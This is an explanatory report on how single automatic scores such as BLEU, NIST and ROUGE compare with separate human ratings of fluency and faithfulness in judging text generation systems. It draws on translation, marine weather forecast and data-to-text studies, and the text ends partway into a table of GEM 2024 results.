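# Single automatic scores and multi-criteria human evaluation: which of them shows how text generation systems differ

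## What one score per system says and what it leaves out

A generation system is a program that produces text from an input. The input may be a sentence in another language (machine translation), a news article (summarisation) or a table of data (data-to-text generation). People who build or buy such systems have to compare them, and research papers commonly do so by reporting one number per system, which gives the reader a ranked list. The number usually comes from an automatic metric, which is a program that scores texts, and sometimes from human raters.

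A text can go wrong in more than one way, and two criteria matter in nearly every task. Fluency is how grammatical, natural and readable a text is in itself. Faithfulness, which translation researchers usually call adequacy or accuracy, is how well it keeps to the content of its input, without inventing or dropping things. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra, 2020), where NLG stands for natural language generation, gives an example from summarisation. A news article reports that an English council is setting up an academy for mental health staff, and one of the sample summaries says the academy "has been put up for sale". That summary is fluent but false. Another system might get every fact right in prose that is unpleasant to read.

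Those two systems need different repairs and suit different users. Whether a single score for each can tell them apart depends on what the score is for. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a survey of some twenty years of criticism of evaluation practice, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) distinguish picking the best system from finding out how good a system is. They think current practice concentrates on picking the best system, and that serious faults show up only when evaluators try to find out how good a system is.

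### How a program scores a text

Most metrics need a reference text, usually written by a person, to compare with the system's output. The best known of these is BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy), which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed for translation in *BLEU* (2002). Their premise was that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one.

BLEU measures closeness by counting shared words and phrases. The program cuts the output into n-grams, which are runs of n neighbouring words, for n from one to four. For each length it computes a precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A word earns credit only as often as the reference contains it. Without that rule the output "the the the the the the the" would score 7 out of 7 against "The cat is on the mat"; with it, the output scores 2 out of 7. The program then takes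 the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, because a two-word fragment such as "of the" could otherwise reach perfect precision:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is 1 if the output is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the reference length and c is the output length.

An example from the survey by Sai and colleagues illustrates the calculation. The reference translation of a French sentence is "The grapefruit is my most loved fruit but the banana is her most loved." One candidate translation differs only in calling the grapefruit "my most expensive fruit". The other candidate reads "Grapefruit is my favorite fruit, but banana is her most beloved." If punctuation and capital letters are ignored, the formula gives these values.

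| | "most expensive" | "favorite" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words found in the reference | 13 of 14 | 9 of 11 |
| Two-word runs | 11 of 13 | 6 of 10 |
| Three-word runs | 9 of 12 | 3 of 9 |
| Four-word runs | 7 of 11 | 1 of 8 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.76 |
| BLEU | 0.78 | 0.29 |

The mistranslation scores well over twice as high as the good translation. This comparison is a little unfair to BLEU, since Papineni and colleagues never meant it for single sentences. They wrote that it needs to match human judgement only on average over a whole test set, where scores that are too low for some phrasings should cancel out scores that are too high for others. But this works only if the errors affect all the systems in the same way. A system that habitually swaps one content word for a wrong one but otherwise stays close to the reference wording would keep its advantage however many sentences the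 test set contained.

The same paper also connects the metric with adequacy and fluency. Its authors held that matches of single words tend to reflect adequacy and that matches of longer word sequences reflect fluency. The formula multiplies the two kinds of evidence together, so a reader cannot separate them in the final score.

Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) introduces the metric usually used for summaries, which likewise counts the n-grams, word sequences and word pairs that an output shares with human-written summaries. The R stands for "recall-oriented", and in its simplest form the metric is the share of the reference's words that the output recovers. On the grapefruit sentence, the mistranslation would score 13 of 14 and the good translation 9 of 14, so ROUGE would also rank the mistranslation higher.

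Later metrics compare more than surface wording. BERTScore compares words by their embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to words in context, so "favorite" can earn partial credit when the reference has "most loved". Other metrics are trained on human ratings. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, describe two that recur in the translation literature, COMET-22 and MetricX-25. (WMT is the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, where teams enter translation systems and metrics to be tested together.) COMET-22 uses the source sentence, the translation and the reference, and was tuned on ratings from earlier competitions. MetricX-25 is based on Google's language model Gemma 3 and was tuned on human scores from 2015 to 2023. Some trained metrics need no reference and compare the translation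 with the source alone. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, note that these are useful where human references are scarce.

A trained metric of this sort still returns one number, and how it weighs different criteria depends on how the raters weighed them when they produced the training scores. Much the same is true of the newest kind of metric, the LLM judge, which is a large language model prompted to rate texts. The WMT25 organisers gave twelve such models the same prompt template and asked each for a quality score, with no further training. The baselines that WMT (2026) listed for this year's metric task still include older metrics such as BLEU, from 2002, and COMET-22, alongside Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra.

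### How people score a text

Human evaluation comes in several forms, and some of them also end in a single score.

The simplest single score is an overall rating. Under WMT's current protocol, annotators mark the parts of a translation that contain errors and then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. A segment is the unit of text being tested, which used to be one sentence and is now often a paragraph. Lavie and colleagues report that in the 2025 guidance, 0 meant "broken", 33 "flawed", 66 "good" and 100 "perfect". Annotators did not have to state what kind of error they had marked, so a translation could get 66 for either stiff wording or a dropped clause.

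Raters can instead judge each criterion separately. At a 2004 summarisation evaluation, they gave every summary one mark for the quality of its language and another for coverage, or how much of the source's meaning it conveyed. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a later analysis that found almost no correlation between the two marks, although a summary did need decent language to reach high coverage. From this and similar findings, they conclude that a single number cannot fully characterise a system.

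Under the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators mark each faulty stretch of a translation with an error category and a severity instead of rating the translation directly. Each error receives a penalty, generally one point if it is minor and five if it is major. Adding all the penalties gives one score per translation. Adding only the adequacy penalties, or only the fluency penalties, gives a score for that criterion from the same annotations.

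A single score can also come from people. A mean of overall human ratings leaves out the same information as BLEU does, even if the ratings themselves are far better information.

### How researchers test a metric against people

Meta-evaluation tests a metric by comparing its scores with human judgements. At the segment level, researchers check whether the metric scores individual texts as people do. At the system level, each system has one score, which is usually the average of its segment scores, as *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024) puts it. BLEU is an exception because it pools the n-gram counts of the whole test set before dividing. Averaging removes much of the noise, so a metric can do well on systems while doing badly on segments.

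The traditional measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation. Write x for the metric's score of a system and y for the human score, and let x̄ and ȳ be the averages over all systems. Then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

The result is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no linear relation, and −1 on a falling line.

Papineni and colleagues used this measure to argue for BLEU. They compared five "systems" that translated Chinese news into English. Three were commercial programs, one was a human translator who was a native speaker of neither language, and one was a human translator who was a native speaker of English. Ten native speakers of English rated the translations from 1 to 5 on readability and fluency alone. Ten native speakers of Chinese who had lived in the United States for several years also rated them, with access to the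 Chinese source. BLEU correlated at 0.99 with the English speakers' ratings and at 0.96 with the Chinese speakers' ratings.

Those figures helped make it seem reasonable to report one number per system. Yet the two groups disagreed about the human translators. The English speakers found the native speaker's translations significantly better. The Chinese speakers found no significant difference at 95 percent confidence, and Papineni and colleagues suggested that they had paid more attention to adequacy than to fluency. BLEU gave the translators 0.26 and 0.19. A reader with only these scores would learn that one translator was ahead, but not that the gap was probably in the English and hardly at all in the content. The metric could still correlate almost perfectly with both groups because two of the five systems were far above the other three.

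Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) showed in *Tangled up in BLEU* that the usual ways of judging metrics are highly sensitive to which translations are tested, especially outliers, which often gives researchers false confidence in a metric. One very bad system widens the range of scores, and because any sensible metric ranks it last, every such metric's correlation with human scores rises.

Pairwise accuracy avoids much of the trouble. The researcher takes every pair of systems and counts how often the metric prefers the one that people prefer:

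pairwise accuracy = pairs that the metric orders as people do / all pairs

Pairs with tied human scores do not count, and guessing yields about 0.5. In the WMT25 results that Lavie and colleagues published, averaged over fourteen language pairs, BLEU reached 0.77, MetricX-25 0.71 and COMET-22 0.70, while the LLM judge GPT-4.1 reached 0.85. BLEU's lead over the trained metrics was surprising given the results of recent years. The organisers suspected that the harder and longer source texts were among the causes, but they did not settle the question. Even GPT-4.1 put about one pair in seven in the wrong order.

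### Five invented systems

Pairwise accuracy, like correlation, compares a metric with one human score. An invented example shows what this comparison can miss. Suppose raters score five systems from 0 to 10 for fluency and for faithfulness, overall quality is the average of the two scores, and a metric reproduces this average exactly.

| System | Fluency | Faithfulness | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
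| A | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The metric gives systems B and C the same score of 5, although B's text is fluent but unfaithful and C's is faithful but not fluent. The metric's correlations don't show this difference. It correlates at 1.00 with overall quality, which is higher than we could expect from any real metric, and at 0.93 with both fluency and faithfulness. A paper that reported these three numbers would give readers the impression that the metric covers both criteria and that there is little more to learn about the systems.

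The correlation of 0.93 is less impressive than it looks. When two criteria have the same variance across the systems and correlate with each other at ρ, their average correlates with each of them at √((1 + ρ)/2). In this example ρ is 0.73, because A does well on both criteria and D and E do badly on both. If fluency and faithfulness were uncorrelated, the average would still correlate with each at 0.71.

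The outlier problem is also easy to reproduce. With only B, C and D, the metric's correlation with fluency is 0.76. Replacing D with a system that scores 0 on both criteria raises the correlation to 0.94, even though B and C haven't changed and the metric is no better at showing the difference between them.

B and C form a discordant pair, meaning that each is better than the other on one criterion. The remaining nine pairs in the table are concordant, meaning that the same system is better on both criteria. No single score can agree with both rankings on a discordant pair. If the metric slightly favoured fluency, it would place B above C and agree with the fluency ranking on all ten pairs, but with the faithfulness ranking on only nine. If it slightly favoured faithfulness, those counts would be reversed. Shayegh and colleagues make this argument about real translation metrics. In the five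 sets of WMT systems they examined, between 26 and 33 percent of the pairs were discordant, compared with 10 percent in the invented example.

Pairwise accuracy against overall quality does not reveal the problem here either. B and C are the only pair on which the criteria conflict, but their overall scores from people tie, so the pair is excluded and the metric gets nine out of nine on the rest.

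The systems can be plotted as points on a chart with fluency on one axis and faithfulness on the other, as Shayegh and Kazemi (2026) do for real translation systems in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*. A point is on the Pareto front if no other point is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Here the front is A alone. If A turns out to be too slow or too expensive to use, the front becomes B and C, since each is better than the other on one criterion, while D and E still trail both of them. A ranked list has to put one of B and C above the other or tie them, and neither arrangement shows that they are good at different things.

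### What it means to "reveal" a difference

Much of the disagreement over single scores arises because people mean different things when they say a method shows how systems differ. They may mean that it ranks the systems by overall quality, that it detects a difference between two of them, or that it identifies the criterion on which they differ.

The invented metric orders the five systems perfectly, assuming that fluency and faithfulness deserve equal weight. Real metrics are much less reliable. WMT released a preliminary ranking of the 2025 translation systems based on automatic metrics alone. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that this ranking might favour systems that generate several candidate translations and use a quality score to choose among them. Such a system has already selected its output for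 the property that the metric measures. The official ranking would be based on human evaluation, which Kocmi and colleagues called more reliable.

Detecting a difference is partly a matter of statistics. Papineni and colleagues tested whether the difference between two commercial systems with BLEU scores of 0.083 and 0.093 was significant. They divided their 500 sentences into 20 blocks, scored each block separately and found a t-statistic of 3.4, where 1.7 was enough for 95 percent significance. WMT has since used the same idea to test metrics. Its official system-level measure in 2024, soft pairwise accuracy, compares the confidence that one system beats another under the metric with the same confidence under the human scores. But more sentences and better statistics would not help with B and C. Their average scores are equal, so a larger test would only make it more certain that their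 metric scores do not differ, even though any reader could tell the two systems apart.

Identifying the criterion on which systems differ is harder still, and a single score can fail to do it even when it ranks the systems and detects their differences correctly. B and C each lead D by two points on the invented metric. B is three points better than D in fluency and one in faithfulness, while C is one point better in fluency and three in faithfulness. The metric correctly shows that both are better than D and by how much on average, but a developer who wanted to know what D's successor had improved would need other evidence.

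How specifically an evaluation needs to identify faults depends on the use. Gehrmann and colleagues point out that faithfulness covers several faults: a summary that turns a "former London mayoral candidate" into a "former London mayor" distorts the source, while one that mentions a "President Sara" has made her up. Some additions are true and welcome. An evaluation with separate scores for fluency and faithfulness distinguishes more faults than a single score does, but it can still combine faults that matter to some people.

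A single score is enough to compare two systems in one common situation, when one system is at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. Any score that rises with each criterion will then put that system ahead, whatever the weights. Nine of the ten pairs in the example are like this. A, for instance, beats each of its four rivals whether fluency counts for a tenth of the total or nine tenths. The metric does have to rise with each criterion, though, which BLEU failed to do on the grapefruit sentence.

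A buyer who sees only one score per system cannot tell whether the higher-scoring system is better on every criterion. Suppose two systems average 6.5 and 5 across fluency and faithfulness. The first could have 6.5 on both criteria and the second 5 on both. Or the first could have 9 for fluency and 4 for faithfulness, in which case the second, with 5 on both, is more faithful. The buyer would need separate scores for fluency and faithfulness to know which case applies.

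## Wind forecasts for oil rigs: metrics that followed clarity but not accuracy

An early study of weather forecasts gives a good example of real systems that differ in the way the invented systems B and C do. In *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics*, Reiter and Belz (2009) compared five automatic metrics with the judgements of experienced readers of marine forecasts, most of them master mariners. The generation systems in the study, built from hand-written rules and simple word statistics, are now outdated, but they make a good test because Reiter and Belz knew exactly how each one worked and which of them chose their own content.

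### Rules, statistics and a flowchart

The texts are forecasts for crews on offshore oil rigs, describing how the wind will change over the day. For 5 October 2000, a professional forecaster wrote "SSW 16-20 GRADUALLY BACKING SSE THEN FALLING VARIABLE 4-8 BY LATE EVENING". This means that a south-south-westerly wind of 16 to 20 knots would turn anticlockwise to the south-south-east and then drop to a light wind with no settled direction. Researchers at the University of Aberdeen had collected 1,045 such forecasts, known as the corpus texts, together with the numerical predictions available to the forecasters.

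A program that writes such forecasts has to select which changes in the wind to mention and then word them. SumTime, the Aberdeen system, does both with hand-written rules. SumTime-Hybrid uses SumTime's wording rules but takes its content from the human forecast for the same day, which the researchers had broken down into wind directions, speeds and times. Four statistical generators built in a framework called pCRU also start from this human-selected content, but differ in how they choose among possible wordings. pCRU-greedy takes the most likely option at each step, while pCRU-roulette draws options at random in proportion to their likelihood. pCRU-2gram picks the text that a model of two-word sequences rates as most likely, and pCRU-random chooses without regard to likelihood.

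The remaining system, Template, is a flowchart that a forecaster had given to the SumTime project. It starts from the numbers and adds a stock phrase with the new value and the time whenever the speed has changed by 5 knots or the direction by 45 degrees. In winds above 15 knots, any change of direction counts. Reiter and Belz followed the steps by hand and never turned the flowchart into software.

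### One rating for texts with the same content

The first experiment left out SumTime and Template. All the other systems started from the content of the human forecast, so the texts for a given day differed mainly in wording. Nine expert readers and 21 people with no experience of such forecasts gave each text a single score from 0 to 5 that covered readability, clarity and general appropriateness.

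Three meteorologists produced the reference texts for the metrics by rewriting and improving the corpus texts as they saw fit. The metrics were BLEU, two versions of ROUGE, a simple string-edit measure of how much the output must change to match the reference, and NIST, an adaptation of BLEU that gives rare n-grams more weight than common ones.

Across the five generation systems, NIST correlated with the experts' scores at 0.84 and with the non-experts' at 0.89. For BLEU, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.80. These figures are encouraging for anyone hoping to save the time and cost of human evaluation. Belz and Reiter's *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of NLG Systems* (2006), an earlier account of the same experiment, gives an even better argument for NIST. It reports that NIST correlated with the experts' average at 0.82, compared with 0.80 for a single expert's scores. Belz and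 Reiter thought NIST might well give a more accurate result than human evaluation if a researcher had good reference texts but could find only one or two experts.

However, the correlation of 0.84 depends on leaving out the corpus texts. With them included, NIST's correlation falls to 0.53 and BLEU's to 0.46. Excluding them made sense because the references were rewritten corpus texts, so every metric ranked the corpus texts first, whereas the experts ranked them third. But the calculation without them was post hoc, as Reiter and Belz acknowledge.

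pCRU-greedy also scored higher than SumTime-Hybrid on all five metrics, although both experts and non-experts rated SumTime-Hybrid highest. The gap in the human ratings was small enough to be due to chance, but Belz and Reiter had a plausible explanation for the disagreement. SumTime writes "by midnight", which forecasters used 184 times in the corpus, compared with 327 times for "by late evening" and 837 times for "later". SumTime's developers chose the rarer phrase because forecast readers were unsure how to interpret phrases with "evening" and knew "later" with a different meaning from another type of forecast. This choice helped readers but lowered the system's score on any metric that measures similarity to forecasters' usual wording.

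A more basic limit of the experiment was that none of these systems chose its own content. Even a perfect correlation between NIST scores and readers' ratings would have shown only that the two agreed on wording. It would not have shown how NIST would score a forecast that left out a change in the wind or got one wrong.

### Separate ratings for clarity and accuracy

Reiter and Belz therefore ran a second experiment in which content varied too. They added SumTime and Template, dropped pCRU-2gram, and recruited 14 new expert readers for 14 new forecast dates. The readers saw the numerical data and rated each text on two seven-point scales, one for "clarity and readability" and one for "accuracy and appropriateness". Clarity corresponds to fluency. Accuracy is somewhat broader than faithfulness, since a reader could presumably mark a forecast down for a poor choice of what to mention as well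 as for a wrong wind speed.

This time the three meteorologists wrote the reference texts from the raw data, without seeing the corpus texts, which removed the unfair advantage of the first experiment. The table gives the average ratings and three of the five metrics, with ranks in brackets.

| Text type | Who or what chose the content | Clarity | Accuracy | NIST | BLEU | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
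| SumTime | the system | 5.04 (1) | 5.07 (1) | 4.67 (5) | 0.187 (5) | 0.155 (6) |
| pCRU-greedy | a forecaster | 4.79 (2) | 4.32 (3) | 5.12 (2) | 0.244 (2) | 0.180 (3) |
| SumTime-Hybrid | a forecaster | 4.61 (3) | 3.96 (5) | 5.22 (1) | 0.281 (1) | 0.227 (1) |
| pCRU-roulette | a forecaster | 4.54 (4) | 3.89 (6) | 4.80 (4) | 0.221 (4) | 0.169 (4) |
| Corpus texts | a forecaster | 4.50 (5) | 4.11 (4) | 4.97 (3) | 0.227 (3) | 0.210 (2) |
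| Template | the system | 4.04 (6) | 4.46 (2) | 3.30 (7) | 0.106 (7) | 0.089 (7) |
| pCRU-random | a forecaster | 3.64 (7) | 3.79 (7) | 4.01 (6) | 0.162 (6) | 0.156 (5) |

Template is the system in the study most like the invented system C. It came second for accuracy, sixth for clarity and last on all five metrics. Its text for 6 October 2000 lists four changes in the wind, with phrases such as "BECOMING 03-08 DURING THE NIGHT". One of the meteorologists covered the same day with two changes and ended with "AND BACKING SW LATER". The Template forecast is thorough but hard to read, and it shares few phrases with what a forecaster would write. Someone who saw only the metrics would conclude that Template was the worst system, behind even the one that picks its wording at random.

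Readers rated SumTime highest for both clarity and accuracy, but BLEU ranked it fifth. SumTime-Hybrid uses the same wording rules as SumTime and differs only in where its content comes from, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the content source. Readers rated SumTime more than a point higher for accuracy, a statistically significant difference, and somewhat higher for clarity. All five metrics gave SumTime-Hybrid the better score, probably because its content, like that of the reference texts, came from a human forecaster. Reiter and Belz argue that such metrics measure how well a text matches what writers do, whereas ratings measure its effect on readers, and that writers do not always produce what is best for readers.

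The correlations differ between the two criteria in the same way. The lower half of the table leaves out SumTime and Template, so all the remaining texts for a given day have the same content.

| Correlation with | NIST | BLEU | ROUGE-SU4 | ROUGE-2 | String edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity, all seven text types | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Accuracy, all seven text types | −0.12 | −0.28 | −0.31 | −0.38 | −0.29 |
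| Clarity, five with the same content | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| Accuracy, five with the same content | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.61 |

With all seven text types, every metric correlates positively with clarity and negatively with accuracy. Without SumTime and Template, the correlations with accuracy turn positive. This doesn't establish that the metrics measure accuracy among similar systems, because clarity and accuracy themselves correlate at 0.74 across the remaining five text types. A metric that correlated with clarity at 0.96 and was otherwise unrelated to accuracy would still correlate with accuracy at about 0.96 × 0.74 = 0.71, slightly more than NIST's 0.68.

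Pairwise accuracy shows a similar pattern. BLEU and NIST rank the seven text types identically. Of the 21 pairs, they order 14 as the clarity ratings do but only 10 as the accuracy ratings do, about as many as expected by chance. Six of the pairs (29 percent) are discordant, and Template is in four of them. This percentage is within the range that Shayegh and colleagues found for translation systems.

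There is some evidence that people who use the forecasts value accuracy more than clarity. In the earlier SumTime project, forecast readers compared pairs of texts and said which was easier to read, which was more accurate and which was more appropriate overall. When one forecast was easier to read and the other more accurate, readers found the more accurate one more appropriate 55 percent of the time and the easier one 18 percent of the time. In the remaining 27 percent they chose neither. Reiter and Belz thought it "a pity" that the metrics were so much better at predicting clarity than accuracy. They advised using such metrics for language quality only with caution and alongside human evaluation, and not using them for content at all.

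### How much seven text types can show

The correlations are based on only seven text types. With so few data points, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be significant at the 5 percent level in a one-tailed test, which looks only for a positive relation, and about 0.75 in the more usual two-tailed test. The correlation of 0.70 between NIST and clarity is therefore significant only because Reiter and Belz used one-tailed tests. They also made no correction for the number of tests, although testing five metrics on two criteria gives ten chances for a correlation to appear significant by luck. They acknowledge that none of their correlations would be significant in two-tailed tests with such a correction. They believed the correlations were real but needed confirmation from larger experiments.

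The sample is also too small to show that the metrics are unrelated to accuracy, even though none correlated with it significantly. For BLEU's correlation of −0.28, the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.85 to 0.60, which is not enough evidence to say that BLEU scores fall as accuracy rises.

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on these correlations. Reiter and Belz also looked for significant differences between text types in the readers' ratings, using a test that doesn't assume the rating scale is evenly spaced and correcting for multiple comparisons. They found three such differences in clarity and four in accuracy. Four of the five metrics predicted all three clarity differences, and ROUGE-2 predicted two. In accuracy, SumTime was significantly better than SumTime-Hybrid, the corpus texts, pCRU-roulette and pCRU-random. The same four metrics predicted only the difference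 from pCRU-random, and ROUGE-2 predicted none of the four.

Template ranked second for accuracy, but it may not really be the second most accurate system, because its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of any other text type. Raters found it significantly less clear than SumTime, but there is no comparable evidence that it was less accurate.

Across the text types, BLEU correlates at 0.94 with the average clarity rating minus the average accuracy rating, more closely than with either rating alone. BLEU was highest for SumTime-Hybrid, which was rated much higher for clarity than for accuracy, and lowest for Template, which was rated higher for accuracy. This pattern is only a hint, because it rests on seven numbers and was found after looking at them. But it suggests that the low correlation with accuracy was more than noise in the ratings, and that readers judged the two criteria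 at least partly separately.

### The opposite result for paraphrases

Four years earlier, Stent, Marge and Singhai (2005) had found roughly the reverse. They tested several metrics, including BLEU, NIST and ROUGE, on computer-generated paraphrases, and the metrics correlated with adequacy but not with fluency. If both results are right, we cannot say in general which criterion a word-matching metric correlates with.

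Reiter and Belz suspected that the reference texts were responsible. Stent, Marge and Singhai used only one reference for each paraphrase, the sentence being paraphrased. A program that changed nothing would therefore get a perfect score and lose none of the meaning. Further changes would lower the score and increase the risk of altering the meaning, but the new sentence could be just as fluent. The metric would then mostly measure how much the program had changed the sentence. This explanation makes sense, but Reiter and Belz did not test it.

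A second explanation is that the systems differed. Espinosa, Rajkumar and colleagues (2010) pointed out in *Further Meta-Evaluation of Broad-Coverage Surface Realization* that the paraphrases came from a program that had learned from a corpus and varied its sentences much more than grammar-based generators do. They studied programs that turn a grammatical analysis of a newspaper sentence back into a sentence. Like Stent, Marge and Singhai, they had only the original sentence as a reference, but BLEU still correlated at 0.60 with adequacy and 0.62 with fluency. So using a single reference taken from the input does not by itself eliminate the correlation with fluency.

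Their study also included a program designed to replace nouns and verbs with dictionary synonyms without checking which sense the sentence needed. It turned "wage floor" into "wage story", for example. Of all the text sources, this program got the lowest average score for adequacy, 3.66 out of 5, and the highest for fluency, 4.71. Although this was the widest gap between the two scores, the usual metrics were least informative about this program's output, where BLEU's correlations dropped to 0.14 with adequacy and 0.21 with fluency.

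The criterion a metric follows therefore seems to depend on how the references were produced and how the systems differ. Gatt and Krahmer similarly suggest in *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) that the purpose and genre of the texts may explain the conflicting findings. The forecast and paraphrase studies also differ in method, since Reiter and Belz compared averages for whole systems, while Stent, Marge and Singhai compared scores for single sentences.

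### Single texts and whole systems

*Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017) tested 21 metrics on three data sets and three newer systems that had learned to write from examples (RNNLG, TGen and LOLS). Each system turned a short list of facts about a restaurant or hotel, such as its name, area and price range, into a sentence for a spoken dialogue system. Crowdworkers rated each text on six-point scales for informativeness (whether it contained all the useful information), naturalness (whether a native speaker could have produced it) and quality (its grammar and fluency).

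The metrics were poor at predicting human ratings of single texts. The highest positive correlation with any human rating was 0.33, which came from simply counting the words in the sentence. BLEU's highest was 0.30. One system wrote "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello", where the reference was "the donatello has internet". Crowdworkers gave the system's sentence a median rating of 6 out of 6, while the word-overlap metrics, converted to the same scale, averaged 1.4.

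The metrics were better at detecting failures than at distinguishing among the other texts. Word-based metrics mostly correlated with informativeness at between 0.3 and 0.5 for texts that people found clearly uninformative, but the correlation barely reached 0.2 for the rest. People rated 79 percent of the texts as good on informativeness and no more than 7 percent of ratings were low, so there were few failures for the metrics to detect.

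Novikova and colleagues nevertheless describe the metrics as reliable at system level. The evidence for this is thin, because each of the three data sets had output from only two systems, which allows just three comparisons. The word-overlap metrics scored the more informative system higher in all three, which would happen by chance one time in eight. Their rankings matched the naturalness ratings in two comparisons and the quality ratings in one.

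| Data set | Higher word overlap | More informative | More natural | Higher quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL (restaurants) | LOLS | LOLS | TGen | TGen |
| SFHotel (hotels) | RNNLG | RNNLG | RNNLG | RNNLG |
| SFRest (restaurants) | RNNLG | RNNLG | RNNLG | LOLS |

The human ratings were often very close, and none of the differences on the BAGEL data was statistically significant. Even taken at face value, the system-level agreement did not show that the metrics measured more than one criterion. A developer who chose LOLS over TGen for its higher word-overlap scores would have picked the system rated more informative, but would not have known that people found its sentences slightly less natural and less well written.

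The word-overlap metrics tracked content for the dialogue systems but clarity for the forecasts, perhaps because the tasks differed. Each dialogue system received a list of facts to express, and people wrote the references from the same list, so a sentence that left out the price range would also lack words found in the reference. The forecast systems, SumTime and Template, had to choose what to mention, and a good choice could differ from the meteorologists' choice.

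In their list of earlier results, Novikova and colleagues also report a "strong positive" correlation of 0.96 between NIST and the quality of the wording in the weather forecasts. That figure covers the five text types with the same content. The correlation for all seven types was 0.70.

Whether automatic metrics correlate with human ratings can depend on the level of analysis, even when the texts, metrics and raters stay the same. Shimorina (2018) showed this in *Human vs Automatic Metrics* with the output of nine systems for 223 inputs, each a small set of facts from a database. She compared crowdworkers' ratings of semantic adequacy, grammaticality and fluency with BLEU, TER (which counts the edits needed to reach the reference) and METEOR (which matches single words and gives more weight to how much of the reference the output recovers). Of the nine correlations between a metric and a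 human criterion, only the one between METEOR and adequacy was significant at system level, while all nine were significant at sentence level, at between 0.49 and 0.73.

Most of the contrast between the sentence-level and system-level results comes from the number of data points, so it doesn't show that the metrics work for sentences and fail for systems. To be significant at the 5 percent level, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 with nine systems, but only 0.05 with some 2,000 sentences. A non-significant result at system level therefore mainly means that there were too few systems to tell, and a metric can reach significance at sentence level while misjudging a great many individual texts. Shimorina considered the sentence-level correlations low and called for better metrics. She also noted that the one-tailed, uncorrected tests that Reiter and Belz had used would have made significance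 easier to reach at system level but the result less robust.

Even at system level, averaging removes only random errors. All five metrics still preferred SumTime-Hybrid to SumTime after averaging over the 14 forecast dates.

Later reviews have mostly supported the cautious reading. Reiter's *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018) covered 284 correlations from 34 papers and found that the evidence supported using BLEU to diagnose problems in translation systems during development, but not using it outside translation, on individual texts or to test scientific hypotheses. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, by Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), still found researchers using metrics inappropriately, and correlations with human judgements were often missing. *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026) cites Belz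 and Reiter's 2006 paper, along with Novikova and colleagues, for the finding that word-overlap metrics correlate "weakly or inconsistently" with human ratings. "Inconsistently" describes the 2006 results better, because NIST correlated with expert ratings at above 0.8.

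## Describing facts from a database: nearly equal averages, opposite strengths

Reiter and Belz had ratings for only seven kinds of forecast, and many of the differences between them could have been due to chance. A recent evaluation of programs that put database facts into words has far more ratings and includes modern language models. It comes from a 2024 shared task run by the research initiative GEM (Generation, Evaluation and Metrics). In the English part, seven teams built systems for the same inputs. *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation and Summarization* (Mille, Sedoc and colleagues, 2024) reported the automatic scores. *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025) reported the human ratings a year later, so the two can be compared for the same texts.

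### True, swapped and invented facts

Each input is a set of two to seven triples. A triple consists of a subject, a property and an object, such as "Barack_Obama, birthYear, 1961". The system must express every triple and add nothing. Unlike SumTime and Template, it does not choose what to mention, so a missing fact is always an error.

The organisers made three versions of each input. The factual version is true. The counterfactual version replaces the original entities with others of the same kind, so Lady Gaga might get Obama's birth year. The fictional version contains names and values that a language model made up, such as a Wonyer Lator born in 4397. The last two versions test whether a system describes the data it receives or relies on what it learned in training. Jobanputra and Demberg (2024), in *TeamSaarLST at the GEM’24 Data-to-text Task*, give the example of an input in which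 baked Alaska comes from France and contains Christmas pudding, and a faithful text has to repeat both claims.

Half of the inputs came from WebNLG, a test set that had been online for more than three years. The other half came from Wikidata and used properties that do not occur in WebNLG. Each half had three versions, making six test sets, and the organisers sampled 180 inputs from each set.

Crowdworkers rated the texts from 1 to 7 on four criteria. They first had to pass a test that included texts with deliberate errors, and only 15 percent of the English candidates did. Two of the criteria measure faithfulness to the input. No-Omissions means that the text contains all the information in the input, and No-Additions means that it contains only that information. The other two measure only the quality of the language. Grammaticality means that the text has no grammatical or spelling errors,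 and Fluency means that it flows well and is easy to read. The organisers collected 62,756 English ratings, 15,689 per criterion.

One sample text about Marcus Aurelius has both kinds of fault. The input lists him as a student of Alexander of Cotiaeum, but the text reverses the relationship, saying in good English that he "supervised" Alexander. This error should lower its scores on both faithfulness criteria, because the text leaves out a true statement and puts a false one in its place. The text also says that he "plays in Roman emperor", which is bad English but more or less understandable.

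### RDFpyrealb and OSU-CompLing

The table shows the average human scores over all six English test sets. The last column is a plain average of the four scores, calculated for this report.

| System | How it writes | No-Omissions | No-Additions | Grammaticality | Fluency | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
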